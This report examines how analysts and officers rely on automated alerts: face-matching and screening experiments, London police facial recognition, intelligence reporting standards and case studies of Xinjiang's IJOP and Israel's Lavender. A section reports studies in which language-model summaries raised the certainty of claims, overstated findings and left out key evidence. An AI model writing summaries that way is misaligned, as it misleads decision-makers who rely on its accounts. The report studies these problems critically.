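A wrong answer from the software makes the task even harder. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* describes experiments in which people compared two faces shown under a label that could give a computer's verdict. When the label gave no verdict, people were right on 74% to 88% of matching pairs and 40% to 69% of pairs showing different people. They generally did worse when the label was wrong, which is the main experimental argument for recording a first judgement before seeing the software's verdict.

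### London's face-recognition cameras

London's Metropolitan Police began testing cameras that compare passing faces with a watchlist in 2016. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covers the last six of the ten trials, which ran from June 2018 to February 2019 (The Register, 2019). Only eight of the 42 matches were correct, a precision of 19%, and officers stopped some of the people the software had misidentified. The force attacked the findings, according to *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019).

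Those figures are also out of date. Between September 2024 and September 2025 the cameras led to 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives a false-alert rate of 0.0003% for more than three million faces, or 10 false alerts. If every arrest followed a correct alert, at least about 99% of alerts were correct.

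The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) shows that in the force's first four deployments of January 2026, cameras scanned about 61,000 faces and compared them with a watchlist of nearly 17,000 people. They raised 33 alerts, none of which the force recorded as false. Officers made 15 arrests and took no action in 14 cases, so even a correct match often did not need a response.

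This precision depends on how many wanted people walk past the cameras. When the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations, the software raised one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false-positive rate, about 0.0003%, was practically the same as the other force's, but the precision was zero rather than at least 99%. A watchlist containing only terrorism suspects would probably give results closer to those of the British Transport Police.

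Officers still have to judge the few false alerts. Of the 10 people whom the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly flagged, officers left four alone and spoke briefly to six, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. Counting every conversation as over-reliance gives a rate of 60%, although with only ten cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. That count is also rather harsh, since a short conversation is one way to check an alert, and none of the six was arrested. But an officer who has seen only correct alerts for months has good reason to trust the next one and very little practice at recognising a mistake.

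Eight of the 10 false alerts concerned people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, but 10 cases are also too few to rule out a real difference.

### Ignored alerts and trusted silence

Airport screening is closer to the work of an operations centre, because screeners look through a stream of mostly harmless bags while software marks the areas that might contain explosives. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) analysed the decisions of 98 professional screeners who had up to 15 seconds for each of 384 X-ray images. Sixteen images showed a bomb built into a laptop or another electrical device. The software flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless images. One group used the software to check devices in separate trays, and another used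 it to check devices inside packed bags, which is harder. A third group checked the trays without the software.

| | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged bombs that screeners dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| Unflagged bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
| False alerts that screeners accepted | 13% | 8% |
| All bombs that screeners found, calculated from the first two rows | 54% | 39% |

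The software alone flagged 75% of the bombs, so the screeners missed many through their own judgement. Within an hour, the same people both dismissed flagged bombs (under-reliance) and cleared unflagged ones (over-reliance), so describing someone as trusting the software too much or too little is too simple.

Huegli and colleagues attribute the missed unflagged bombs to over-reliance. That is probably only part of the reason, because these bombs were very hard to see. The group without software found fewer bombs than the group that viewed the same trays with it, so unaided screeners missed many of them too. Each screener saw only four unflagged bombs.

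False alerts and misses do different kinds of damage. False alerts lead to the cry-wolf effect, which can appear even when precision is much higher than a counter-terrorism centre would expect. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* found that screeners ignored about half of the genuine alerts on difficult targets when the software had a precision of 30% and a false-positive rate of 20%. The hypothetical detector for airline passengers had a precision of 0.18%. Its analysts would have minutes to gather more information, compared with the screeners' 15 seconds, which should help, but they would also see genuine alerts far less often.

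If the software rarely misses a threat, people who search unflagged cases rarely find one, and they gradually stop searching. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more errors of over-reliance with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. So improving the software's hit rate can make people less likely to catch the threats it still misses. Moving the alert threshold only trades missed threats for false alarms, or the reverse.

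The second problem is worse in centres that use software as a filter than at an airport, because analysts see only what the software passes on, while an airport screener sees every bag.

An alert can also distract people from a different threat. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, studied 99 baggage screeners using software designed to detect only explosives. For some screeners, the false alerts appeared on bags that had a gun or knife elsewhere in the image. Their miss rate for knives was about 8 percentage points higher than that of screeners whose false alerts appeared on harmless bags. They may have stopped searching after checking the marked area. An analyst could similarly rule out a name match and close the file without noticing a threat in another message.

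### Why people miss rare targets

People find a smaller share of threats when threats are rare, partly because they stop searching sooner. If nearly every quick look ends in a correct "nothing here", a longer look seems like wasted time.

The same evidence is also weaker grounds for suspicion when threats are rare. Suppose a detail is 50 times as common in genuine threats as in harmless cases. If half of all cases are threats, the odds are 50 to 1 that a case with that detail is genuine. If one case in 1,000 is a threat, the odds are only about 1 to 20, so the case is probably harmless. Dismissing it is reasonable, but an analyst who always does so will miss every genuine threat for which that detail is the only clue. Analysts can instead ask whether the chance of a threat is high enough to justify another five minutes, which it may be at 1 to 20. This helps more than telling them to concentrate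 harder, which does not change the odds.

Most experiments include far more targets than real work does, because they would otherwise take too long. White and colleagues included the right face in half of their lists, but they cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. They also cite an identity-checking experiment in which people were worse at detecting mismatches when these made up only 10% of cases. The passport staff's score of 48% may therefore overstate how well they perform at work. In the 2025 airport experiment, 24% of images contained a weapon or a bomb, and Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced alerts to do more harm at a real checkpoint.

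Airports reduce the effect by making targets less rare. Software inserts recorded images of weapons and bombs into pictures of real bags. Together with covert tests, this raises the share of bags that appear to contain a target to about 2% to 4%. A counter-terrorism centre can similarly plant false case files among real ones, though a convincing file takes more work to make than a picture of a gun.

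### Advice about friendly and enemy aircraft

Airport screeners and passport officers do narrow tasks they know well. In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn tested how people in general respond to AI advice on a national security question, using 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw a partly hidden aircraft for up to ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They then received advice described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

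People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% probability of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people with a little knowledge, who are impressed by AI but don't yet know to expect its mistakes. This is plausible, but the figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they are not rates of over-reliance. The differences are also modest, and the survey predates the spread of chatbots, so a middling background in AI probably means something different now.

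Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. After adjusting for differences such as skill and AI background, they estimated how often wrong AI advice led people to change their answer to match it. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, this happened 8.3% of the time for cadets and 18.2% for the public. This is some evidence that people can learn to resist bad advice, but it does not prove that military training was responsible. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds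 right against 52%, and they took the test three years after the public did.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all trials, and conclude that under-reliance was the more common error. That figure is hard to interpret because it appears to include people who were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer. The number of trials behind it is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. Their figure for following wrong advice does not have this problem, because it counts only people who changed their answer.

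### Which remedies help

Explaining an alert can make analysts trust it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that the most effective designs push people to verify the output themselves. An explanation comes from the same software as the mistake, so it isn't an independent check. "Shares a phone number with a former suspect" accurately states why the software flagged the pool cleaner, but it makes the wrong conclusion more convincing. A better explanation would link to the entry in the old file and show its date, so that the analyst could see that the number might have changed owners. Showing evidence for and against an alert, as Singh and colleagues' software did for intrusion alerts, is also promising.

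A confidence score helps only if it is accurate and the analyst knows what to do with it. A detector's scores are calibrated if, for example, 20% of the alerts with a score of 20% turn out to be genuine. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) simulated analysts triaging cyber security alerts using scores in different ways. One analyst pursued only alerts with an uncalibrated score of at least 70%. Another used calibrated scores and pursued anything above 9%, the right threshold if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alert. The second analyst had far lower losses from misses and false alerts combined.

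No person took part in the simulation, and much of the gain must have come from the lower threshold. The design labels alerts "highly uncertain" when their probability is between 45% and 55%, and has the analyst pursue these as a precaution. But with a threshold of 9%, the analyst would pursue them anyway, and the decisions in doubt are those near 9%. A display that marks a 10% alert as "low uncertainty" could lead a busy analyst to close it.

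General statements about reliability can also mislead. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The matched members of the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other in this experiment, though the cadets' response seems sensible. Before a centre tells analysts to trust a program because it has passed its tests, it should make sure that the tests resembled the analysts' own cases.

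Delaying the software's output takes only about 30 seconds an alert. The face-matching results suggest that it should help, because people judge better without a wrong label in front of them. It would not prevent every error, since everyone in the aircraft experiments answered before seeing the advice and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The delay could also make people cling to their first judgement when the software is right. None of these experiments compared early and late display among analysts with a realistic amount of time. The better-supported benefit is that recording analysts' first judgements lets the centre measure how often the software changes their minds, and in which direction.

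Experience alone does little to improve face matching. White and colleagues found no relationship between passport officers' accuracy and their years of service, though individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. An earlier study, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), found that officers who compared photographs with the people in front of them accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs, and again length of experience or training made no difference. The specialist examiners did much better, perhaps because of their training or because people who are good at the work stay in it. Feedback on right and wrong answers has improved face matching in other experiments, while some recommended training methods have failed. Because individuals differ so much, testing staff before assigning them to a task may improve accuracy more than training everyone.

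A second reader takes a lot of staff time and can even lower accuracy. In the example of 1,000 test alerts, the first analyst accepted the software's judgement 930 times, including 60 times when it was wrong. Suppose a colleague with the same habits independently rereads those 930 alerts and has the final say. The colleague catches 24 of the 60 errors but wrongly rejects 29 right answers. The team now catches 64% of the software's errors instead of 40%, but its overall accuracy falls from 91% to 90.5%.

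That may be worthwhile if the 24 errors include a missed attacker and the 29 new ones lead only to another check. For routine alerts, it wastes 155 hours, at ten minutes per alert. It is better for the two readers to discuss a disagreement than for the second to overrule the first, because one may have seen a fact the other missed. If the second reader sees the first's conclusion before judging the alert, the two will tend to make the same errors and the benefit will shrink. The law requires two people for some decisions, regardless of these figures.

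The most drastic remedy is to stop analysts from dismissing alerts. In both airport studies, Huegli and colleagues recommend that every flagged bag be searched further, while screeners keep checking the images for anything the software missed. If screeners in the 2022 experiment had followed that rule, and the searches had worked perfectly, they would have found 85% of the bombs in trays and 80% of those in bags, instead of 54% and 39%. They would also have searched 34 harmless items instead of three or four.

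An airport can require a check on every alert because swabbing or opening a bag is quick. A counter-terrorism centre could do the same with checks that nobody outside would notice, such as confirming a date of birth before closing a name match. If the rule required surveillance or a police stop, every false alert would lead to an intrusion.

### When deferring to the software is rational

If software is right more often than analysts, training them to doubt it can seem perverse. The formula for team accuracy supports this objection. Analysts who replace more right answers than wrong ones make the team less accurate, and this happens more easily as the software improves. The broader research on people and AI that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed also supports the objection.

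The objection holds for some kinds of case but not as a general rule. The two airport experiments used software with the same 75% hit rate. Screeners did much worse than the software at finding bombs built into electrical devices, which people can hardly see, and deferring to its alerts would have caught many more of them. But they found 90% to 93% of ordinary bombs, which trained screeners recognise well, including most of those the software had missed. Clearing a bag because the software raised no alert would have been a serious mistake there. A centre needs to know which of its alerts resemble each kind, and it cannot learn this from a single accuracy figure for the software.

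Software may now match faces better than an ordinary analyst can. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that the average person makes errors 20% to 30% of the time when comparing unfamiliar faces, and it counts neural networks as experts, alongside forensic examiners and people with exceptional natural ability. An ordinary analyst who overrules good software because two noses look different is probably making the result less accurate. But the analyst can check facts that the software cannot, such as whether the man on the watchlist was in prison on the day the footage was recorded.

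This suggests that where tests have shown the software does better than analysts on a certain kind of case, an analyst who disagrees with its output should accept it unless they can name a reason the software could not have taken into account. The reason might be a new report, a faulty record, or a type of case that the tests did not cover. An analyst who only has a feeling that the output is wrong can ask a colleague to look at it, but does not have enough reason to overrule it.

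Even if software is right 99% of the time about whether two records describe the same person, a centre may reasonably spend an hour looking for a mistake before it sends armed officers.

If analysts accept every output, the centre also can no longer collect the evidence that justified trusting the software. Its records will show perfect agreement whether the software is right 99% of the time or has fallen to 80% because plotters changed their methods. To detect such a decline, the centre has to keep some people judging alerts without seeing the software's output. Judging twenty alerts a day this way would take about four hours.

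## Reporting an assessment and choosing a response

After an analyst checks an alert, a senior officer usually decides what happens next, often quickly and without seeing the original records. The analyst's report must therefore include enough of the evidence for that officer to choose well. Britain and the United States publish standards for such reports. Studies of reports drafted by software come mostly from disaster relief, medicine and cyber security. Evidence about the responses comes from counter-terrorism and war, but much of it is disputed.

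### What goes into the report

For the man whose chemical order matched a closed MI5 file, a short report might contain the following invented details.

| What to report | The chemical order |
|---|---|
| What the software detected | A supplier reported an order for a chemical that can be used in explosives. The buyer's phone number appears in a closed file. |
| Which system raised the alert | Software that compares phone numbers. A language model drafted the summary, and the analyst read the originals. |
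| How often such alerts are right | Analysts followed up 400 similar alerts. In 18 cases the person had returned to terrorism. |
| What the analyst checked | The buyer's pool-cleaning business is three years old. |
| What is unknown | Whether the phone number has changed owners since the file was closed. |
| The judgement | Less than a 5% chance that he has returned to terrorism. Confidence is low, because the link depends on one phone number. |
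| What would change it | A date of birth that matches the old file, or a second order from another supplier. |

Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets similar requirements. Under its common standards (PHIA, 2025), analysts separate information from assumptions, identify critical gaps, include important contrary evidence and keep a fully referenced copy for audit. A judgement should also be testable, with a hypothesis, a probability and a timeframe. For example, an analyst could write "he is unlikely to attempt an attack in the next three months" instead of "he may be dangerous", which no outcome could prove wrong.

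The report should also state how much material nobody read. CREST describes a test in which people acting as analysts looked for a terrorist plot in more than 450 reports of intercepted communications. Participants with software that ranked the reports personally scored 18% to 22% of them, while those without it scored 65%. The software users were also more accurate and finished 59 minutes sooner on average. Most participants were students, so professionals may not see the same gain. An officer told that "an analyst reviewed 450 reports" would be misled if the analyst had assessed about 90 and left the rest to the software.

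### Why a score of 0.95 is not a 95% chance of an attack

A match score often measures only how similar two records are. Suppose face recognition software gives a score of at least 0.95 to one in 100,000 pairs of photographs of different people. If it compares one face with a million records, it will return about ten strangers at or above that score. Even if the right person is also on the list, the eleven candidates have on average a 9% chance each of being that person.

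Even a calibrated score of 0.95 means only that the two records are 95% likely to concern the same person, whatever that person is doing. Suppose the chemical buyer is 95% likely to be the man in the closed file. In the invented example of 20,000 closed files, 20 people had returned to terrorism, which gives odds of 1 to 999 for any one of them. If those 20 are 50 times as likely as the others to order this chemical, the order raises the odds to 50 to 999, a probability of 4.8%. Allowing for the 5% chance that the buyer is someone else brings it down to about

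0.95 × 4.8% ≈ 4.5%.

The chance of an attack is lower than 4.5%, because returning to terrorism also includes raising money and spreading propaganda. The report should therefore state separately that there is a 95% chance he is the same man, a 4.5% chance he has returned to terrorism, and a smaller, unknown chance of an attack.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose that one person in 10,000 in some group is a threat, so the prior odds (the odds before any alert) are 1 to 9,999. Two alerts then arrive about the same person, and each would multiply the odds by 100 if it arrived alone. If they are independent, the odds become

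(1 / 9,999) × 100 × 100 = 10,000 / 9,999,

or a probability of about 50%. If the second alert merely repeats the first, the odds remain 100 to 9,999, or about 1%. The same two alerts on a screen could therefore justify an urgent investigation or only a few more record checks.

The correct multiplier for the second alert compares two probabilities, both of which take the first alert into account:

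P(second alert | threat, first alert) / P(second alert | harmless, first alert).

A copied alert will follow the first one whether or not the person is a threat, so both probabilities are 1 and the multiplier is also 1. Many real pairs of alerts are partly independent. For example, two rules might use different travel records but respond to the same sudden trip. If the second alert only triples the odds, the probability rises from 1% to about 3%.

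The five border records about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, the Boston Marathon bomber, all originated from one Russian warning. The warning deserved attention on its merits, but its repetition across five records did not make it more credible.

Language models create more opportunities to count the same evidence twice. If a model reads an alert and writes that the man "has suspected links to terrorism", a second program may treat that sentence as new intelligence. Analysts can prevent this by tracing each alert to its original source and reporting the number of sources, not the number of alerts. They should also avoid adjusting twice for how rare terrorists are. The past record of 18 genuine alerts in 400 already reflects that rarity and the value of a phone match, so only evidence from outside the match should change the estimate.

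### Putting a probability into words

PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains a "probability yardstick" that gives standard terms an approximate numerical meaning. The US equivalent is *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

| British term | Approximate range | US term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
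| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

A probability of 40% is a "realistic possibility" in London and "unlikely" in Washington, which matters when the two countries exchange warnings.

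PHIA prefers words because a figure such as 55% would make most intelligence judgements look more precise than they are. This reasoning suits judgements about someone's intentions better than alerts whose accuracy the centre has measured. Almost all counter-terrorism alerts also fall into the bottom band. The airline passenger flagged by software with a precision of 0.18% and the chemical buyer at 4.5% are both a "remote chance", although the buyer is 25 times as likely to be a genuine threat. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alert, the threshold for acting is 1%, which the buyer exceeds and the passenger does not. Reports on alerts should therefore give a rough number as well as the standard term, because an officer who sees only "remote chance" may reasonably assume that nothing needs doing.

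Both countries also separate probability from confidence, which describes how sound the basis for the judgement is. An analyst could put the chance of an attack at 2% after months of surveillance or after reading a single phone record, but in the second case one new fact could change the estimate completely. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low according to the information they have, how rigorously they examined it and how complex or changeable the situation is. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can easily confuse "high confidence" with "high probability".

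The National Intelligence University found that the US directive had never defined the confidence levels, so agencies used them inconsistently. The directive also does not apply to purely law enforcement information, so police and intelligence reports about the same person in a joint centre might follow different rules unless the centre's managers agree on a common set.

"Possible" is a particularly poor word for a report because some people take it to mean a probability near zero and others one near 50%. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to put numbers on eleven expressions of probability. The models' average for "possible" was about 51%, against about 37% in earlier studies of people. They generally ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave somewhat higher numbers for "unlikely" and "improbable".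 The test used isolated words, so a model may do better in context. A centre that lets a model turn numbers into words should still give it the official yardstick and check that the model follows it.

### What senior officials want to know

A well-written report can still fail if its reader does not know how to interpret an AI system's output. The Alan Turing Institute studied this problem at the request of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. It also draws on an election security exercise in which another 16 senior officials received invented results from a plausible AI classifier.

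The officials trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They considered its output a good reason to start an investigation but not enough by itself for high-stakes action. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted other intelligence to support the result. Their technical knowledge varied so much that the experts dominated parts of the discussion. One participant said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

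Hughes and colleagues recommend giving everyone a judgement in plain language, with a technical annex or a short expert briefing available on request. The analyst remains responsible for evaluating the error rates and allowing for them in the judgement. Participants generally agreed that the final report usually needs to say only that AI was used. One worry was that details about a tool could lead readers to give the tool too much weight.

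That advice suits a long assessment in which AI played a small part. A counter-terrorism officer may have little to go on except the alert, and then its precision belongs in the first few lines. The study did not cover operational decisions or warrant applications, which make up much of a centre's work. Its participants also knew they were being observed, and they gave their views in 2023 and early 2024, when AI was far less familiar. Their demand for corroboration is still sound, as long as the second source is independent of the first.

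### When a language model writes the summary

A language model can write a report that covers the expected topics but contains very little of the necessary evidence. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 261 reports that models wrote from social media posts about five natural disasters with 121 reports by humanitarian organisations. On one cyclone, the best set of machine reports covered the expected topics about as fully as the professional ones, scoring 0.827 out of 1 against 0.821. But across the three main disasters, the machine reports matched only about 5% to 11% of the official figures published the same day. They also gave their date, issuing organisation and authority less often than the professional reports.

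Most of those official figures did not appear in the posts, so a better model could not have found them there. A centre would have the same problem if a model summarised a suspect's messages without access to a foreign agency's report about him. Kumar advises reviewers to check the figures, dates and sources in a draft instead of its headings.

Models can also make a cautious claim sound more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five language models to rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. In one example, a model changed a statement that a lung disease might explain a chest X-ray finding into a statement that it did. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a sentence as to lower it. When one model paraphrased the medical sentences repeatedly, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after the first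 version and 40% after the fifth. Instructions to preserve certainty helped but did not solve the problem.

Another language model did the scoring in that study. Its scores matched the average human judgement more closely than a typical individual's did, though people often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain. The repeated rewriting matters especially in intelligence, because a report may pass from an analyst to a supervisor, a liaison officer and a minister's office, with someone shortening it each time. One precaution is to keep the probability, confidence rating and sources in fixed fields that software copies without rewriting.

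Models can also drop the limits on a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals and looked for conclusions broader than the research supported. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* puts the rate of inaccurate conclusions at up to 73%. In a police report, the equivalent would be turning "his number appears in a closed file" into "he is known to MI5".

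*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), the study of 50 real security incidents mentioned earlier, took place in a working team at Google. The model's summaries left out important details in 35% of comparisons with human ones and contained factual errors in 42%. Analysts preferred the human version 61% of the time. When analysts edited the model's draft, however, reviewers preferred the result in 77% of comparisons and the purely human version in 11%. The model dates from 2024 and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but edited drafts may well keep their advantage.

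None of these experiments measured whether the reader made a better decision. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) found no paper in its field that tested whether decisions made with AI-assisted intelligence were faster, more accurate or better calibrated.

### A ladder of responses

The right response depends on both how likely the threat is and how much harm the response would do to an innocent person. British law, for example, sets different conditions for each step.

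| Response | Evidence required | Who authorises it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record check | A lawful purpose, for which an alert may be enough | The analyst, within the rules for each database | Minutes |
| Further inquiry, including surveillance or interception | Reasons why the intrusion is necessary and proportionate | A senior officer for covert surveillance in public; a minister and a judicial commissioner for interception | Hours to weeks |
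| Questioning at a port or airport | No prior suspicion | A police officer with counter-terrorism powers | Up to six hours |
| Arrest | Reasonable suspicion that the person is a terrorist | The arresting officer | Immediate |
| Detention before charge | A continuing need to hold the person, for example to obtain evidence | Police for up to 48 hours, then a judge | Up to 14 days |
| Lethal force by police | An honest belief that it is absolutely necessary to protect life | The officer who fires, sometimes on a commander's instruction | Seconds |

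More intrusive responses do not always require stronger legal grounds. Questioning someone at an airport is more intrusive than many inquiries, but it requires no suspicion. A centre could lawfully send officers to question many of the passengers its software flags. At a precision of 0.18%, and if each interview took an hour, officers would spend about 556 hours questioning harmless people for every genuine threat. The centre therefore has to set a stricter threshold than the law requires.

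An arresting officer must personally have grounds for suspicion. In a case about a terrorism arrest in Northern Ireland, the House of Lords ruled in 1996 that a superior's order was not enough, although the officer could rely on information from others. The same reasoning suggests that an on-screen instruction to arrest would not be enough on its own either, so the centre has to pass on the facts behind the alert.

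The rule for weighing the harm of false alerts against the harm of misses cannot settle these choices alone. If a wrongful arrest did one ten-thousandth of the harm of an attack, the rule would justify arresting nearly 10,000 innocent people to stop one attacker. The law prevents this by requiring reasonable suspicion, which must rest on evidence about the individual. When that evidence is missing, the lower steps remain available and often produce the evidence an arrest needs. This answers officials who might object that the law accepts a preventable attack. A record check that finds a different date of birth can also end the matter before the person knows about it.

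If police arrest the chemical buyer before they know what the chemical is for, they may have to release him without charge, and the arrest will have alerted anyone working with him.

### When there is no time for a second check

Suppose software reports a person with a gun in a busy station, officers are two minutes away, and one in 20 such alerts is genuine. The operator cannot spend ten minutes consulting a colleague. Sending the officers and holding incoming trains outside the station is reasonable even though the alert is probably false, because the trains can continue once it proves false. Shooting the person based on the alert alone would kill someone harmless 19 times out of 20.

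The operator should tell officers that the software has reported a gun, that nobody has confirmed it, and that most such alerts are false. Without the word "unconfirmed" in the message, officers may assume that someone has already checked. While the officers travel, the operator can use the two minutes to study the video and correct the message.

In July 2005 London police killed an innocent man after an uncertain identification, though no software was involved. The day after four failed bombings, they were watching a block of flats connected with one of the suspects. Surveillance officers thought that Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician who lived there, might be the suspect, but never positively identified him. The armed team was not in place when he left home. By the time it caught up with him he had reached an underground station, and officers shot him on a train. Police might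 have stopped him in the street earlier in his journey, but the delay left them believing that they had to either kill him or let a bomber board a train. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police of breaching health and safety law.

A centre can prepare for such alerts by deciding in advance which temporary measures an operator may order alone. Similarly, British interception law lets a minister issue a warrant in an urgent case before a judicial commissioner approves it, but the commissioner must review it within three working days. Urgency does not justify the same shortcut for the most severe responses, because a later review cannot undo a shooting.

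### Xinjiang: detention after a flag

China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) shows how harmful a response can be even when the software detects exactly what officials set it to find. The platform combines data about residents of Xinjiang, a region in north-western China, and flags people for officials to investigate. Police there have used it during what the government calls its "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism".

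Human Rights Watch (2019), an international advocacy group, reverse engineered the mobile app that officials use to communicate with the platform. The app is direct evidence of the behaviour and kinds of people the system was built to target. The South China Morning Post's *China’s big data policing platform ‘arbitrarily’ targets Uygurs in Xinjiang* reports the group's finding that the platform flagged people for legal activities, including travel and personal relationships.

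Evidence linking flags to detention comes partly from leaked documents. Human Rights Watch (2020) obtained a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and concluded that the platform had apparently flagged them before officials evaluated them and sent them to "political education" camps. According to a classified police bulletin that journalists published in 2019, the platform produced 24,412 names in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of those people to "education and training" and placed 706 in criminal detention.

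The Chinese embassy in London called the leaked documents fabrications. China's government says the camps were vocational centres that taught job skills and countered extremism. It also says that its measures stopped terrorist attacks and that all the trainees had "graduated" by the end of 2019. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity, a finding China rejected.

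If the bulletin is genuine, officials sent nearly two-thirds of the people flagged that week to the camps. A more accurate detector would not have solved this, because detaining people for travelling abroad would be arbitrary even if the software identified every traveller and nobody else. Human review offers little protection when the reviewers use the same definition of a threat as the software.

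### Lavender: testimony and denial

Accounts of Lavender, an Israeli military intelligence system used in Gaza, depend much more on testimony. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Dawn, the magazine reported that the army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. Fortune (2024) reported that the officers said they spent only seconds verifying a target, mostly by confirming that it was a man. Fortune said it could not verify their accounts.

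The Guardian also published the story after speaking to the same sources (SiliconANGLE, 2024). This shows that a second newsroom found the officers credible, but both reports rely on the same six people. A reader who counted the reports as independent would make the same mistake as an analyst who counts a copied alert as separate evidence.

The Israeli military denies using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. In a passage quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the military said the database was not a list of "confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and check that it meets the relevant definitions.

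Both sides agree that Lavender exists and brings together intelligence about suspected militants. They disagree about whether it judged who was a militant and whether officers really checked its output. Officers under pressure may skip an independent examination that a directive requires, so the rule could exist and the testimony could still be true. Records of individual decisions could settle the question, but they are secret.

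According to Ynetnews, the officers also said that Lavender was 90% accurate in a random sample. If this means that 90% of the people it marked were militants, 1,000 of every 10,000 were not. Confirming that a target was male would have removed few of those mistakes if nearly everyone on the list was a man. The true accuracy could be higher or lower, depending on who checked the sample and how loosely they defined a militant.

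The allegation concerns permitted civilian deaths as well as detection errors. One source told The Guardian that they had been authorised to kill 15 to 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking target. In armed conflict, the law allows attacks on enemy fighters without the imminent threat that police would need. But it requires precautions and prohibits attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military advantage. A strike can break this limit on civilian harm even if the software identified the target correctly. The military says that its strikes comply with these rules and that it investigates exceptional incidents.

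### The warnings before 7 October

Israeli commanders had warnings but responded too weakly before the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The Israeli military admitted in summaries of its own inquiries, published in February 2025, that it had failed to protect civilians and that its intelligence officers had wrongly believed Hamas was deterred from a large war. They had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault across the border but considered it beyond the group's ability.

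The night before the attack, intelligence officers noticed several unusual signs, including the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. The military and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, later said that Hamas had activated such cards before without attacking. Senior officers discussed the signs in the early hours and sought more information, but had not ordered a general alert along the border when the attack began at about 6:30 a.m.

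Several soldiers who watched the border cameras said afterwards that they had reported Hamas training near the fence for months and that superiors had dismissed their concerns. The New York Times described emails in which an intelligence analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely resembled the captured plan. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu says security chiefs told him Hamas was deterred and did not warn him of an impending war. The military's findings support the first part of his account but do not settle how far government policy contributed to the mistake.

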